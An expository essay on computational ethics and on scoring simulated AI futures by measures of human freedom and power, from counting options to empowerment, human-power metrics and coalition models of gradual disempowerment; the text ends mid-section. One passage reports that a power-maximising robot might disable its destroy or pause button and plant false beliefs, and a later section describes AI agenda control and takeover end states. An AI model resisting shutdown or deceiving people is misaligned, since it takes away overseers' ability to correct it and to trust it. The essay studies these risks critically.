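# Computational ethics and the simulation of AI futures: can models show which paths preserve human freedom?

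## What is the proposal to simulate ethical futures?

The simulation of ethical futures is a proposed method for comparing policies on artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone adopts them. A researcher models a society on a computer, runs the model forward under each policy, and judges the resulting histories by a moral standard. The standard here is freedom, meaning that people who have handed much of their work and many of their decisions to AI systems can still choose between real alternatives and reverse their choices.

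This programme combines work from several fields, with no single school or founding text behind it. Economists and philosophers devised formal measures of freedom, mathematicians model how people and AI systems change one another, computer scientists populate simulated towns with characters run by language models (generative agents), and strategists think about humanity's long-run prospects. The closest term for the programme is "computational ethics", which researchers already use for at least three kinds of work.

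### Three uses of "computational ethics"

Some researchers use "computational ethics" to mean machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that follow moral rules. The handbook chapter *Computational Approaches to Morality* (2023) reports that most computational work on morality concerns moral decision making, and that much of it consists of rule-based systems based on formal logic, with a more recent turn to systems that learn from rewards.

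Others mean modelling human moral judgement in order to explain it, and they test a model by whether it gives the same verdicts as people. One such model covers the question "what if everyone did that?". It estimates how many people would want to do the act, works out the consequences if all of them did it, and converts the result into a degree of moral acceptability.

The remaining use of "computational ethics" is for simulation, in which researchers program a population of simple actors and watch how moral behaviour or its social results develop over time. Alicia Ruvinsky used the term this way in 2008, when she called for artificial societies whose members adopt different ethical theories and then interact. Lasquety-Reyes (2023), in *Computer Simulations of Ethics*, supports the same kind of work but avoids the name because readers may take it to mean machine ethics or the professional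 ethics of programmers. Mazreku (2022), in the bachelor's thesis *Overview of Computational Ethics*, settles on a definition broad enough to cover all of these uses, the application of computational methods to ethical issues.

The proposal to simulate futures belongs to simulation research, but it has to borrow a method for putting a moral standard into a form that a program can apply. The most developed framework for doing this comes from researchers with a different goal.

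### The framework of Awad and colleagues

In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) aim to study ethics as the neuroscientist David Marr studied vision, by describing a human capacity exactly enough that engineers could program it. They want this work both to inform the design of ethical AI systems and to describe human moral judgement in computational terms.

Awad and colleagues propose a computational version of reflective equilibrium. In ordinary reflective equilibrium, a person compares general moral principles with judgements about particular cases, and gives up or amends one or the other where they conflict, until they agree. (Beisbart, Betz and Brun have built a formal model of this process.) In the computational version, the principles are expressed as logic, formulas or code, and the judgements come from representative samples of experts and the public. Researchers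 then look for conflicts between the two in a growing set of test cases, some of them simulated.

The main example is kidney exchange, where a program matches donors to patients. "Make as many matches as possible" is an easy principle to program, but several sets of matches may reach the same maximum and give kidneys to different people. So the designers ask the public which features of a patient should count, and use the answers to break ties. Tests on patient data may then show that a principle that seems reasonable, such as favouring patients in good general health, disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses at once. The designers then revise the principle and test it again.

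Simulation has a modest role in the proposal by Awad and colleagues. Researchers may use it to check a system before release, or to study how people and machines adapt to each other. Human drivers, for instance, might learn to cut in front of cautious self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues do not propose to forecast societies, but people who simulate futures can adopt their practice of stating a value exactly and then checking it against cases. They also warn that an emphasis on algorithms may lead researchers to ignore or abandon moral concepts that are hard to formalize, a warning that clearly applies to freedom.

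### Older simulations in moral philosophy

Philosophers were simulating morality well before this proposal. Most of their simulations began from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators would.

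Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, entered "moral robots" in tournaments of such games and found that they beat amoral competitors. One of these programs, as Lasquety-Reyes recounts, used an idea from the philosopher David Gauthier, cooperating with those who cooperated and defecting against the rest. It did better than programs that simply pursued their own payoff. Another program did better still in a mixed population by cooperating only when this was both necessary and sufficient to secure the other player's cooperation. Danielson thought that his results applied better to firms and machines than to people, whose intentions are harder to read and whose emotions linger.

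Brian Skyrms turned to fairness in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, explains his model with a small example. Two people divide 10 units, and each may demand 3, 5 or 7. If the demands add up to more than 10, both get nothing. A whole population plays this game repeatedly, and people imitate successful demands. The replicator dynamics are a common rule for how demands spread. If *x* is the share of people making a certain demand, *f* their average payoff and *F* the whole population's average payoff, then *x* changes at the rate *x*(*f* − *F*), so demands that earn more than average become more common.

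Populations of this kind usually end with everyone asking for 5. The only other stable outcome is a mixture of people who demand 3 and people who demand 7. A low demander always gets 3, while a high demander gets 7 from a low demander and nothing from another high demander. The two do equally well on average when three-sevenths of the population are low demanders. (O'Connor describes the low demanders as the majority, which is true for demands of 4 and 6 but not for these.) Everyone then averages 3, compared with 5 in the fair population, and the fair outcome's greater efficiency makes populations more likely to reach it.

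O'Connor argues that one small addition undermines the model's optimistic account of how fairness arises. Suppose each person has a label, green or yellow, that makes no difference to ability or wealth, and people can treat the two labels differently. A pattern can then become stable in which yellows always demand 7 from greens and greens always settle for 3. A green who holds out for 5 gets nothing, since 5 and 7 add up to more than the 10 available. In an early model of this type, by Axtell and colleagues, two groups still reached the equal split most often, but they also regularly settled into unequal ones. Someone who left the labels out of the simulation would not have seen this inequality between groups.

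The outcome also depends on who interacts with whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Philosophy* gives an example with eight simple strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If everyone plays everyone and copies the most successful, constant defection takes over. If players on a grid play and copy only their neighbours, Tit for Tat wins. This strategy cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. Alexander's *The Structural Evolution of Morality* (2007) applied this kind of test to trust, fairness and retribution, on grids and several kinds of network.

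In his review of *The Structural Evolution of Morality*, the economist Herbert Gintis called the models toys with only a tenuous relation to social reality, and complained that with enough special assumptions they can produce whatever the modeller wants. He added that much of the simulation was superfluous, because a theorem already shows that every stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. But the bargaining game has several equilibria, fair and unfair, and the theorem does not determine which one a population reaches. The complaint about special assumptions is harder to answer. Skyrms himself called the replicator dynamics a natural place to begin and not the whole story, and held that a result matters more if it survives changes to the dynamics. He also admitted that he had no good account of how coalitions form, a point Kitcher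 (1999) took up in his review of Skyrms's book. That is a large gap for anyone who wants to model how groups gain or lose control over a society.

The closest precedent for judging whole simulated histories is *Evolving Ethics* (2010), by Mascaro, Korb, Nicholson and Woodberry. They built a world of agents that eat, reproduce and die, ran it many times with and without a given practice, and compared the total welfare. They found that suicide and abortion were sometimes justified in extreme conditions such as famine, and that rape was never justified. But these results depend on welfare numbers that the programmers chose. They set the direct harm to a rape victim at 70 units of health, for example, and Lasquety-Reyes asks why it should not be 100 or 150. Changing that number would presumably not change the verdict on rape, but similar changes might alter verdicts on closer questions, which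 include most questions of AI policy.

### The proposal as a procedure

Replace welfare with freedom, and the practice with an AI policy, and the result is roughly the proposal:

1. Describe the state of a society, meaning everything the model tracks about it at one moment.
2. Write rules for how that state changes, with a version for each AI policy.
3. Run the rules forward to generate trajectories, the sequences of states that the society passes through.
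4. Score each trajectory for freedom.
5. Compare the policies by their scores.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a town lets an AI system allocate its public housing. The council is weighing two policies. Under the "single offer" policy, the system assigns each household a home, which the household must accept. Under "open choice", the system shows each household three homes, and the household may refuse any of them.

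The simplest tool is a dynamical model, a set of equations for how a few quantities change over time. Let *W* be the number of households on the waiting list, *a* the number that join each month, and *h* the share of the list that the system houses each month. Then next month's list is *W* + *a* − *hW*. Suppose 50 households join each month, and the single offer houses 5% of the list a month, while open choice houses only 4% because refusals slow it down. The list stops changing when arrivals equal departures, at *W* = *a*/*h*. That gives 1,000 households and an average wait of 20 months under the single offer, and 1,250 households and 25 months under open choice.

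An equation like this treats all households alike. An agent-based model gives each household its own income, relatives and wishes, and the social outcome results from how the households interact. In the classic example, also about housing, the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of agents on a grid in the 1970s and had each one move if too few of its neighbours were of its own kind. Clear patches of segregation appeared even when every agent would stay as long as a third of its neighbours were like it. Open choice in the invented town might likewise sort families into separate districts that none of them had asked for, and the equation for the waiting list could not show this.

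Both kinds of model need values for their parameters. Calibration means setting those values from data, as the council does when it estimates *h* from its records for 2021 to 2024. Validation means testing the model on data not used for calibration, such as the records for 2025. A good fit to the calibration years is weak evidence for the model, since the modeller chose the parameters to produce that fit. If no town has ever tried open choice, the council has no records for that policy, and the 4% is a guess. Many of the most important AI policies also have no records to calibrate from.

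Schelling concluded only that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, not that they had produced it in any actual city, where much worse causes may have been at work. When Bruch and Mare put smoother preferences, based on survey data, into the model, they reported that the effect vanished. Other researchers then found errors in Bruch and Mare's simulations. Testing a model against real data can go wrong even when the model is simple enough to fit on a checkerboard.

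### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

The council could ask its modeller for a forecast, a conditional projection or a scenario. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as "in December 2030 the list will probably hold between 900 and 1,100 households". To make one, the modeller must predict rents, migration and the council's own decisions. A conditional projection is a claim about what would follow from stated assumptions, such as "if the council adopts the single offer, and 50 households keep joining each month, the list will settle at 1,000". Such a claim can be sound even if the council never adopts the policy. A scenario is a possible course of events with no probability attached. For example, the council could ask which policy would cope if the town's largest employer closed and applications tripled within a year.

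The proposal rests on three claims, each of which could be wrong even if the others are right. One is that freedom can be measured. In the town, open choice scores three times as high as the single offer if we count the homes open to each household, but the single offer does better if we count the months a family spends in a relative's spare room. The equation doesn't determine which measure to use, and someone has to choose before step 4 can begin.

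Another claim is that the future of freedom can be predicted. This requires rules that are accurate today and stay accurate as people react to the policy. For example, if families learn that refusing a home tends to get them a better one, refusals will rise and the 4% will fall.

The last claim, that the results can guide a choice, may hold even where prediction fails. Since the list settles at *a*/*h*, it will be 25% longer under open choice whatever the number of applications, so the council can compare list length under the two policies without forecasting applications. This comparison assumes that the system houses a fixed share of the list. If supply is the real limit, and only 40 homes fall vacant each month, the list grows by 10 households a month under either policy and the difference disappears. A modeller who had tried both versions would advise the council to count the vacant homes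 first.

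## How can a person's freedom be measured in a model?

To score a simulated history for freedom, a modeller needs a rule that turns a description of someone's situation into a number, or at least a ranking. The choice of rule depends on what freedom is. On one common view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. The economist Amartya Sen objected that people may face no interference and still be unable to do much, because they are poor or ill or never went to school. He proposed looking at capabilities, the things a person can actually do or be. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree whenever somebody else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. He calls this domination, and the classic example is a slave with a kind master.

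Suppose a family in the invented town wants to live in its northern district. If no rule keeps the family out, nobody is interfering. If the family can also pay the rent, and the building has a lift for the grandmother's wheelchair, they have the capability to live there. But if a housing officer can end any tenancy without giving a reason, the family is still dominated, even if the officer is kind.

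### Counting options

Most formal measures start from the opportunity set, the options open to a person at a given time. Economists rank these sets by choosing axioms, which are requirements that any sensible ranking should meet, and then finding the rankings that meet them all. In the lecture slides *Freedom*, Ryan (2012) notes that this approach takes the possible options as given and so ignores "negative freedoms", which concern interference.

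Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, used three axioms:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom. Someone who can only take the train has no choice, and neither has someone who can only take the bus.
- Strict monotonicity: two different options together offer more freedom than either one alone.
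- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank against each other.

Only one ranking satisfies all three of these seemingly modest conditions: a set with more options offers more freedom, and sets of equal size offer equal freedom.

The proof starts with {train} and {red bus}, which rank equally because neither offers a choice. By independence, we can add the bicycle to both, so {train, bicycle} ranks equally with {red bus, bicycle}. In the same way, we can swap any option in any set for one outside it without changing the set's rank, so all sets of the same size must rank equally. The set {train, red bus} ranks above {train}, and adding the same options to both keeps the larger set higher. Removing an option therefore always lowers a set's rank, and only the number of options matters.

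Suppose that Anna can travel by train, car or bicycle. Ben can take any of four buses, which run on the same route at the same times and differ only in colour. By this theorem Ben has more freedom of choice, because he has four options and Anna has three, but hardly anyone would accept that conclusion.

The no-choice axiom discards all information about what the options are, and independence extends this to larger sets. The no-choice axiom ranks {train} and {blue bus} equally. Independence keeps them equal when we add a red bus to both, so a choice between a train and a bus ranks equally with a choice between two colours of bus. Independence is the natural axiom to give up, since a red bus adds a lot to a train and almost nothing to a blue bus. Strict monotonicity is also doubtful, and Pattanaik and Xu later agreed that some extra options would not "normally" make a person freer.

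In a simulation the problem is worse, because the number of options depends on how finely the programmer describes them. If the housing program lists every flat in a tower block separately, one tower can appear to offer more freedom than all the other districts together.

### Weighing options by diversity

One repair is to count kinds of option. The modeller states which options are similar, sorts each set into the smallest possible number of groups whose members are all similar, and counts the groups. Anna then has three kinds of transport and Ben has one. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, showed that ranking sets by this count is the only ranking that satisfies a revised list of axioms, which keeps the no-choice axiom and rewrites the others to account for similarity.

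The repair assumes that somebody can say, yes or no, whether two options are similar. Two flats on the same staircase are similar for most people, but not for a wheelchair user if only one is on the ground floor. Similarity can also decrease gradually. A flat is much like one ten minutes further from the centre, and that one is much like another ten minutes further still, but the first and last flats in the series may be two hours apart.

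Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing sets of options by the range they cover. If homes differ only in rent, a choice between one at €400 and one at €900 covers the same range as a choice among ten from €400 to €900. Range alone does not count the homes in between, and she also looked at ways to compare sets when one covers a wider range and the other has more options. Her criterion avoids a yes-or-no judgement of whether options are similar, but it needs measurable features, and someone has to decide which features count.

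### Weighing options by possible preferences

Another repair is to consider what the options are worth to the person. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sorts measures by how much they use preferences. A measure that uses no preferences can only count options. If it uses one known preference, a set of options is worth as much as the best option in it. If Anna likes the train best, she is just as well off with the train alone as with all three means of transport. An AI assistant that always guessed her favourite could therefore take away everything else without lowering her score.

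More interesting measures allow for several possible preferences. In 1979 David Kreps analysed how people choose a menu now when they will pick an item from it later and don't yet know what they will want. Kenneth Arrow later applied the idea to freedom. In his measure, the freedom a set of options gives a person is the average value of the best option under each preference the person might come to have, weighted by the probability of that preference.

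In an example with invented numbers, Anna is equally likely to want speed or exercise tomorrow. The train is worth 10 to her if she wants speed and 2 if she wants exercise, the bicycle is worth 2 and 10, and any bus is worth 6 and 3. The train alone scores 6, while the train and bicycle together score 10. Ben's buses would score 4.5 for her, whether there were four or forty. A car worth 8 and 1 would add nothing to the train and bicycle, because it would never be her best option.

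Foster's "effective freedom" compares sets of options without using probabilities. One set ranks above another only if it does at least as well under every preference on the list. The train and bicycle together beat the buses for both speed and exercise. The train alone beats the buses for speed but loses for exercise, so neither of those two sets ranks above the other.

Either way, the modeller has to supply the list of possible preferences, and an AI policy may change what belongs on it. Suppose Anna follows an assistant's recommendations for years and comes to want only speed. The train alone then scores 10 instead of 6, though she has gained no options. The narrower people's tastes become, the fewer options they need for a perfect score. A modeller can avoid this by fixing one list before comparing policies, but must then justify counting preferences that nobody in the simulated future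 still has.

### Empowerment

The measures described so far assume that people get whatever option they choose. Bervoets replaces opportunity sets with game forms, in which the outcome also depends on what others do. Game forms better fit a society full of AI systems, because those systems may reinterpret, delay or override a person's request.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a suitable measure in 2005 called empowerment, which is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols, *I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*), where *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the later state and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The maximum is over all the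 probabilities with which the person might choose each action.

Suppose a household can apply for a home in the north, south, east or west of a town, and always gets the district it applies for. If it chooses each district with equal probability, the uncertainty about where it will live is 2 bits, the most that four outcomes allow. No uncertainty remains once the application is known. Empowerment is the difference, 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

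Then the council installs an AI system with a default that sends applicants for the north, south and east to the same new estate. Only applications for the west still work. If the household kept choosing evenly among the four boxes on the form, it would land on the estate three times out of four, and the mutual information would be 0.81 bits. Applying for the west half the time raises this to 1 bit, the maximum. Counting the boxes would not reveal the loss, because the form still has four. If the system also mistakenly swaps the two outcomes for one application in ten, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits.

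So empowerment falls when people lose control over outcomes, even if their menu of options stays the same. But it can still rank Ben's four buses above Anna's three means of transport. If the model records the colour of Ben's bus as part of the state, he has 2 bits of empowerment and Anna has only 1.58. Empowerment also does not measure whether anybody would want the outcomes, and it is calculated as a maximum, for an ideal actor who is never confused by a long menu.

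### Heitzig and Potham's metric of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tried to deal with goals and confusion together. They wanted an objective that would lead an AI system to increase people's power without learning what each person wants. Because their formulas give every state a number, a modeller could also use them to score simulated futures.

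The metric starts from a wide range of possible goals. A goal is a set of states a person might want to bring about, such as all the states in which she lives in the north. For each possible goal, the model calculates how likely she would be to reach it if she had it. The robot doesn't try to guess which goals she has, because people's preferences change and their behaviour doesn't reliably reveal them. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the total by wanting things more intensely. But the modeller still chooses the list of goals, and if every colour of bus is a separate goal, Ben again scores higher.

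To estimate the probabilities, the model needs an account of how people act. In Heitzig and Potham's version, people sometimes follow habit and otherwise pick better actions more often than worse ones. A parameter β sets how reliably they do so. People also expect the robot to take the worst action it has not committed itself to avoid. Heitzig and Potham say they assume this to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. When they calculate whether a person will succeed, they use what the robot would actually do.

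Next, the metric combines the goals by raising each probability to a power ζ greater than 1, adding the results to get a total *X*, and taking the base-2 logarithm of *X*. In what follows, ζ is 2, as in their experiment. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits of power, so the household above goes from 2 bits to 1 under the AI default, just as with empowerment.

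Squaring the probabilities penalizes risk. If a person can choose between two certain outcomes, *X* is 2 and power is 1 bit. With four goals, each with a 50% chance, *X* is 4 × ¼ = 1 and power is 0 bits. The penalty applies even to people with no control. A household that the system always sends to the same district scores 0 bits. If the system instead picks one of four districts by lottery, whatever the household asks for, *X* is 4 × 1/16 = ¼ and the household scores −2 bits. Neither household has any influence, and empowerment is zero for both. The metric therefore measures a mixture of control and predictability, and a society can raise its score by becoming more predictable.

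The metric builds in aversion to inequality when it combines individual values of *X* into a total. In the simplest setting, each person contributes −1/*X*. Going from one certain option to two therefore adds 0.5 to the total, while going from ten to eleven adds less than 0.01. The general formula replaces *X* with *X* to the power ξ, where ξ is 1 in the simplest setting and higher values make the aversion stronger.

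Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive most of these formulas from axioms, much as Pattanaik and Xu derived counting. They also prove how far the metric protects a person's last bit of choice. Suppose everyone has 1 bit, and a policy would take it from one person to benefit *k* others. No gain to the others can outweigh the loss as long as *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this protects the person against gains to only one other. Two people who each went from two options to five would outweigh the loss. To protect one person's last choice against any gains to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20. The gridworld experiment in the 2025 paper used ξ = 1, which made no difference with only one human, but a model of a country would need a far higher value to protect individuals in this way.

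Finally, the metric adds up power over time, with less weight on the distant future and an extra penalty for periods in which power is low. In a small model, Heitzig and Potham calculate the sum by backward induction, starting with the final states and working back one step at a time to the present. At each state they work out how people would pursue each possible goal, what the robot would do, how likely people are to achieve each goal, and what the state is worth as a result.

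This works only if a history never returns to an earlier state, because with loops the equations can have more than one solution. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, with a single person and two states, there are three solutions for some values of β, because a person who doubts that the better action is worth much takes it less often, which makes it worth less. Large models also can't be calculated exactly, so a simulated society would need approximations, and Heitzig and Potham are unsure that their learning method always converges.

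### What their examples show

Their most substantial test was a small gridworld in which a locked door stood between a human and the human's goal. The robot received no reward for helping the human reach that goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, because an open door increased the number of places the human could reach. The test is a proof of concept with one robot, one human and one door, so it provides little evidence about a society.

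The other examples are calculations. In one, the robot chooses how many options to offer, and it offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) because people make more mistakes with longer menus. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. This is an improvement on counting options or measuring empowerment, since a robot maximising either would offer the longest menu available. But a person with β = 2 picks the wrong option from a menu of six about 40% of the time, and I doubt many people would call that menu ideal.

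The robot also asks for confirmation before it acts. In the 2025 paper, with a 10% error rate and a fairly patient human, it asks twice. In the 2026 paper it asks once, because the revised formula also includes the delay when everything goes right. A small change in how the model treats time therefore changed the robot's behaviour.

The treatment of the off switch is more worrying. Heitzig and Potham find that the robot will generally leave its pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, since a destroyed robot can never help anyone again. It leaves the destroy button working only if people are very unlikely to press it. If it estimates that its help is valuable enough, it may disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another where this improves their chances of reaching their goals. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such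 effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total human power as measured by the metric. But a community might reasonably want to get rid of a system that serves it well, and under this metric losing that option can count as a gain in power.

### An earlier attempt: agency preservation

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) propose a formal definition of AI behaviour that preserves people's control over their future. They argue that an AI system can do what people intend and still erode that control, because it may change what they intend. They also review evidence from psychology that people can feel in control when they are not. Their definition therefore depends on what people will be able to do later, rather than on whether they approve now.

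At any time a person has a set of goals, restricted to those that promote well-being. Each goal has a value *f*, which reflects its usefulness and the person's capacity to achieve it. The person's freedom, *F*, is the sum of these values. The AI system estimates the value each goal would have after a proposed action. It then chooses the action with the highest sum of ordinary reward and the total future freedom of everyone affected.

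Mitelut and colleagues saw that if a model adds up the values of a person's goals, a large gain in one goal can justify the complete loss of another. Suppose a person has two goals worth 5 each, and an action would raise one to 12 and reduce the other to 0. The total rises from 10 to 12. To prevent this, they multiply the value of any goal that has declined by a penalty factor. But when a goal is lost completely, the factor is multiplied by 0, so the total is still 12 and the penalty has no effect. Subtracting the loss from the total would work better. The total would then be 12 − 5 = 7, and the action would no longer look like an improvement.

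More fundamentally, this measure differs from Heitzig and Potham's by counting only worthwhile goals. This keeps pointless options, such as different bus colours, from inflating the score, but somebody has to judge which goals are worthwhile. Mitelut and colleagues think people are poor judges of how an action will affect their future agency, and that AI systems must increasingly make these evaluations.

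### Options held at a master's pleasure

This does not yet address the case of the kindly master. Suppose Ruth and Tom can each live in any of the town's four districts. Ruth has a legal right to choose, which the courts enforce. Tom can choose because the operator of the housing system lets him. On Pettit's view, Tom is not free, because the operator could withdraw any district at any time without giving a reason, even though the operator never has and never will.

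Ruth and Tom have four options each, so counting options gives them equal freedom. Measures of diversity also rate them equally, because the four districts are the same, and so do measures based on possible preferences if Ruth and Tom have the same range of tastes. All these measures depend on the set of options, not on how a person came to have it. Empowerment is 2 bits for both of them, because every application leads to the home requested.

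A modeller could add some risk that the operator changes his mind. On Heitzig and Potham's metric, if three districts each had a 5% chance of being unavailable when Tom wanted them, he would have 1.89 bits compared with Ruth's 2. But this treats the operator as an impersonal hazard, like bad weather. Tom could reduce the risk by flattering the operator and never complaining, so his score would rise as he became more servile. The case as described also involves no such risk.

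Of the measures here, only the 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's metric can give Ruth and Tom different scores without any such risk. Suppose the operator is the robot itself and has committed itself to nothing. Tom expects the worst whatever he applies for, so all four applications look equally useless to him, and the model has him choose at random unless habit guides him. If he chooses at random, he gets the district he wants one time in four and scores −2 bits. Heitzig and Potham work through a similar case, in which a human presses one of two buttons to tell the robot what to do. A fully rational human has 1 bit if the robot has committed itself to what each button does, and −1 bit if it plans to respond to the buttons but has not committed itself.

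I would not rely on this result, because Tom loses power only through his own confusion. If applying for the north even slightly improved his worst-case chance of getting it, a perfectly rational Tom would apply for it. The robot always grants his request, so he would be back at 2 bits. The worst-case assumption also covers only the robot. In the model, people expect ordinary behaviour from other people, so if the operator is a human landlord or official, Tom counts on the usual kindness and again scores 2 bits.

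In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham adopt an axiom under which a person's capability depends only on how likely each course of events is, given how the robot and the people actually behave. If Ruth and Tom act alike and the operator never interferes, these probabilities are the same for both, so any measure that satisfies the axiom must give them the same score.

Mitelut and colleagues cite Pettit, but they describe non-domination as having several valuable goals to choose from, and Tom has as many such goals as Ruth. Their proposal could even let an AI system dominate Tom. If the system decides which of his goals count and nobody can overrule it, he depends on its judgement as he now depends on the operator's goodwill.

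I think it would be better to calculate two scores for each person, one assuming the powerful act as expected and one assuming they do the worst they could without anyone stopping them. Ruth scores 2 bits both times. If the worst the operator could do is assign Tom to one fixed district, Tom scores 2 bits on the first and 0 on the second. The difference between his scores shows how much of his freedom depends on someone else's goodwill. This approach would work with either empowerment or Heitzig and Potham's metric.

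The modeller has to decide which harms count towards the worst case. Ruth's neighbour could burn her house down, and parliament could repeal the law that protects her. If every conceivable harm counts, nobody is free. Pettit's theory concerns unchecked power, so the modeller has to include checks such as courts, elections and appeals, and specify what each would prevent, including which groups could change the law if they agreed. This adds a lot to a model of a housing list. But suppose the council gives Tom an appeal that reliably overturns any refusal. The operator was already granting all his requests, so his expected score stays at 2 bits, while his worst-case score rises from 0 to 2. A simulation that tracked only the system's actual decisions would show no effect from the right of appeal.

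## When does a society's path keep its options open?

Whole societies have safeguards like Tom's right of appeal, and can lose them without anyone feeling less free at the time. If a council dismisses the only staff who could run its housing office without AI, tenants lose nothing that week. So a modeller has to ask whether people's freedom can last, as well as how much they have now.

### Gradual disempowerment

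In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over society by handing tasks and decisions to AI in many small steps. No AI system has to rebel or seize power. Economies and states have always depended on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence gives people leverage even where they have no vote, since they can strike, stop buying or refuse orders. If AI does the same jobs better and more cheaply, the dependence ends and people lose that leverage.

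*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the hypothesis that firms will replace workers and then remove people from economic decisions, AI-generated content will transform culture, and the state will become an effective bureaucracy run by AI with little democratic participation. Institutions would slowly stop serving human interests, and in practice nobody could reverse the drift.

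*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, adds a stage in which people will probably compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output expresses values that people working alone would not have expressed, important work can drift away from human values while people are still doing it.

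Jedlička thinks such accounts are unlikely to come true as written, because they don't specify the social mechanisms involved. He examines the work of Kulveit and colleagues alongside a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both use only positive feedback, where each loss makes the next more likely, and leave out the negative feedback that could slow or reverse the process. They also show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could set off major conflicts before the AI exists.

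A simple equation with invented numbers shows how AI's eventual share of decisions depends on the rate at which people take them back. Let *d* be the share of important decisions that a society leaves to AI. Each year institutions hand over 10% of the decisions people still make, and people take back a fraction *k* of those that AI makes. The share stops changing when 0.1(1 − *d*) = *kd*, which gives *d* = 0.1/(0.1 + *k*). If people take nothing back, AI ends up with every decision. If they take back 5% a year, it ends up with two-thirds, and if they take back 10%, with half.

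Jedlička is right that a model without *k* assumes its conclusion. But he gives no estimate of *k* either, and opposition might backfire, for example if a government facing strikes automates faster. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that *k* will fall as *d* rises if people's ability to take decisions back depends on their economic and political importance.

Some commentators object that if every AI system faithfully served its user, people could have their own systems defend their interests. That would help, but a household whose labour nobody needs may not be able to afford a system as capable as its landlord's.

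To test any of this, researchers need a way to measure who holds influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists three research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues: distinguishing helpful AI assistance from AI that displaces human influence, finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically compromised, and measuring which interventions work. It adds that even for military AI, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it clearly.

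### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose such a framework in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research institute RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its agreement is enough to settle a decision, and minimal if it would no longer be decisive after losing any one member. Moon and Boudreaux track over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

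Suppose the invented town's council has five human members and decides by majority. Any three can settle a matter, so there are 10 minimal coalitions, all of them human. The council then gives a vote to each of two AI systems. A majority is now four out of seven, which makes 35 minimal coalitions. Only 5 are all human, while 20 contain three humans and one AI, and 10 contain two humans and both AIs. The all-human share has fallen from 100% to 14%, although every human councillor still has a seat and a vote.

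Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement. In another, human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. If the original council abolished two seats, any two of the three remaining members could settle a matter, so there would be just 3 minimal coalitions. Their members would all still be human, so a modeller who looked only at composition would miss the change.

The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which AI shapes the alternatives that people get to choose from. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes it as the subtlest of the three, since people won't know about the options that AI has excluded. But an AI system can control an agenda without hiding anything. Suppose the five councillors are choosing a site for new homes, and rank the sites as follows:

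- Two prefer the north, then the east, then the south.
- Two prefer the east, then the south, then the north.
- One prefers the south, then the north, then the east.

North beats east by 3 votes to 2, east beats south by 4 to 1, and south beats north by 3 to 2. Suppose the council votes on two sites and then puts the winner against the third. If everyone votes honestly, the site that enters last always wins. An AI system that sets the order of votes can therefore choose the site, even though the council still has 10 minimal coalitions, all made up of humans.

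Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. No group can then settle anything unless it includes that whole coalition, and nobody else's agreement makes any difference. The coalition could be one AI system, which would then be a dictator, but it could also be a human king or a council of five people that requires unanimity. If three AI systems ruled by majority vote, there would be three minimal coalitions, and people would still have no power. So a modeller can't tell whether humans have lost control from the number of coalitions alone, and has to look at who is in them.

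The structure also doesn't explain why people could never regain control. Boudreaux gives three reasons: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. These are claims about how a society changes, so a modeller has to support them separately from the count.

### Copies, advisers and vetoes

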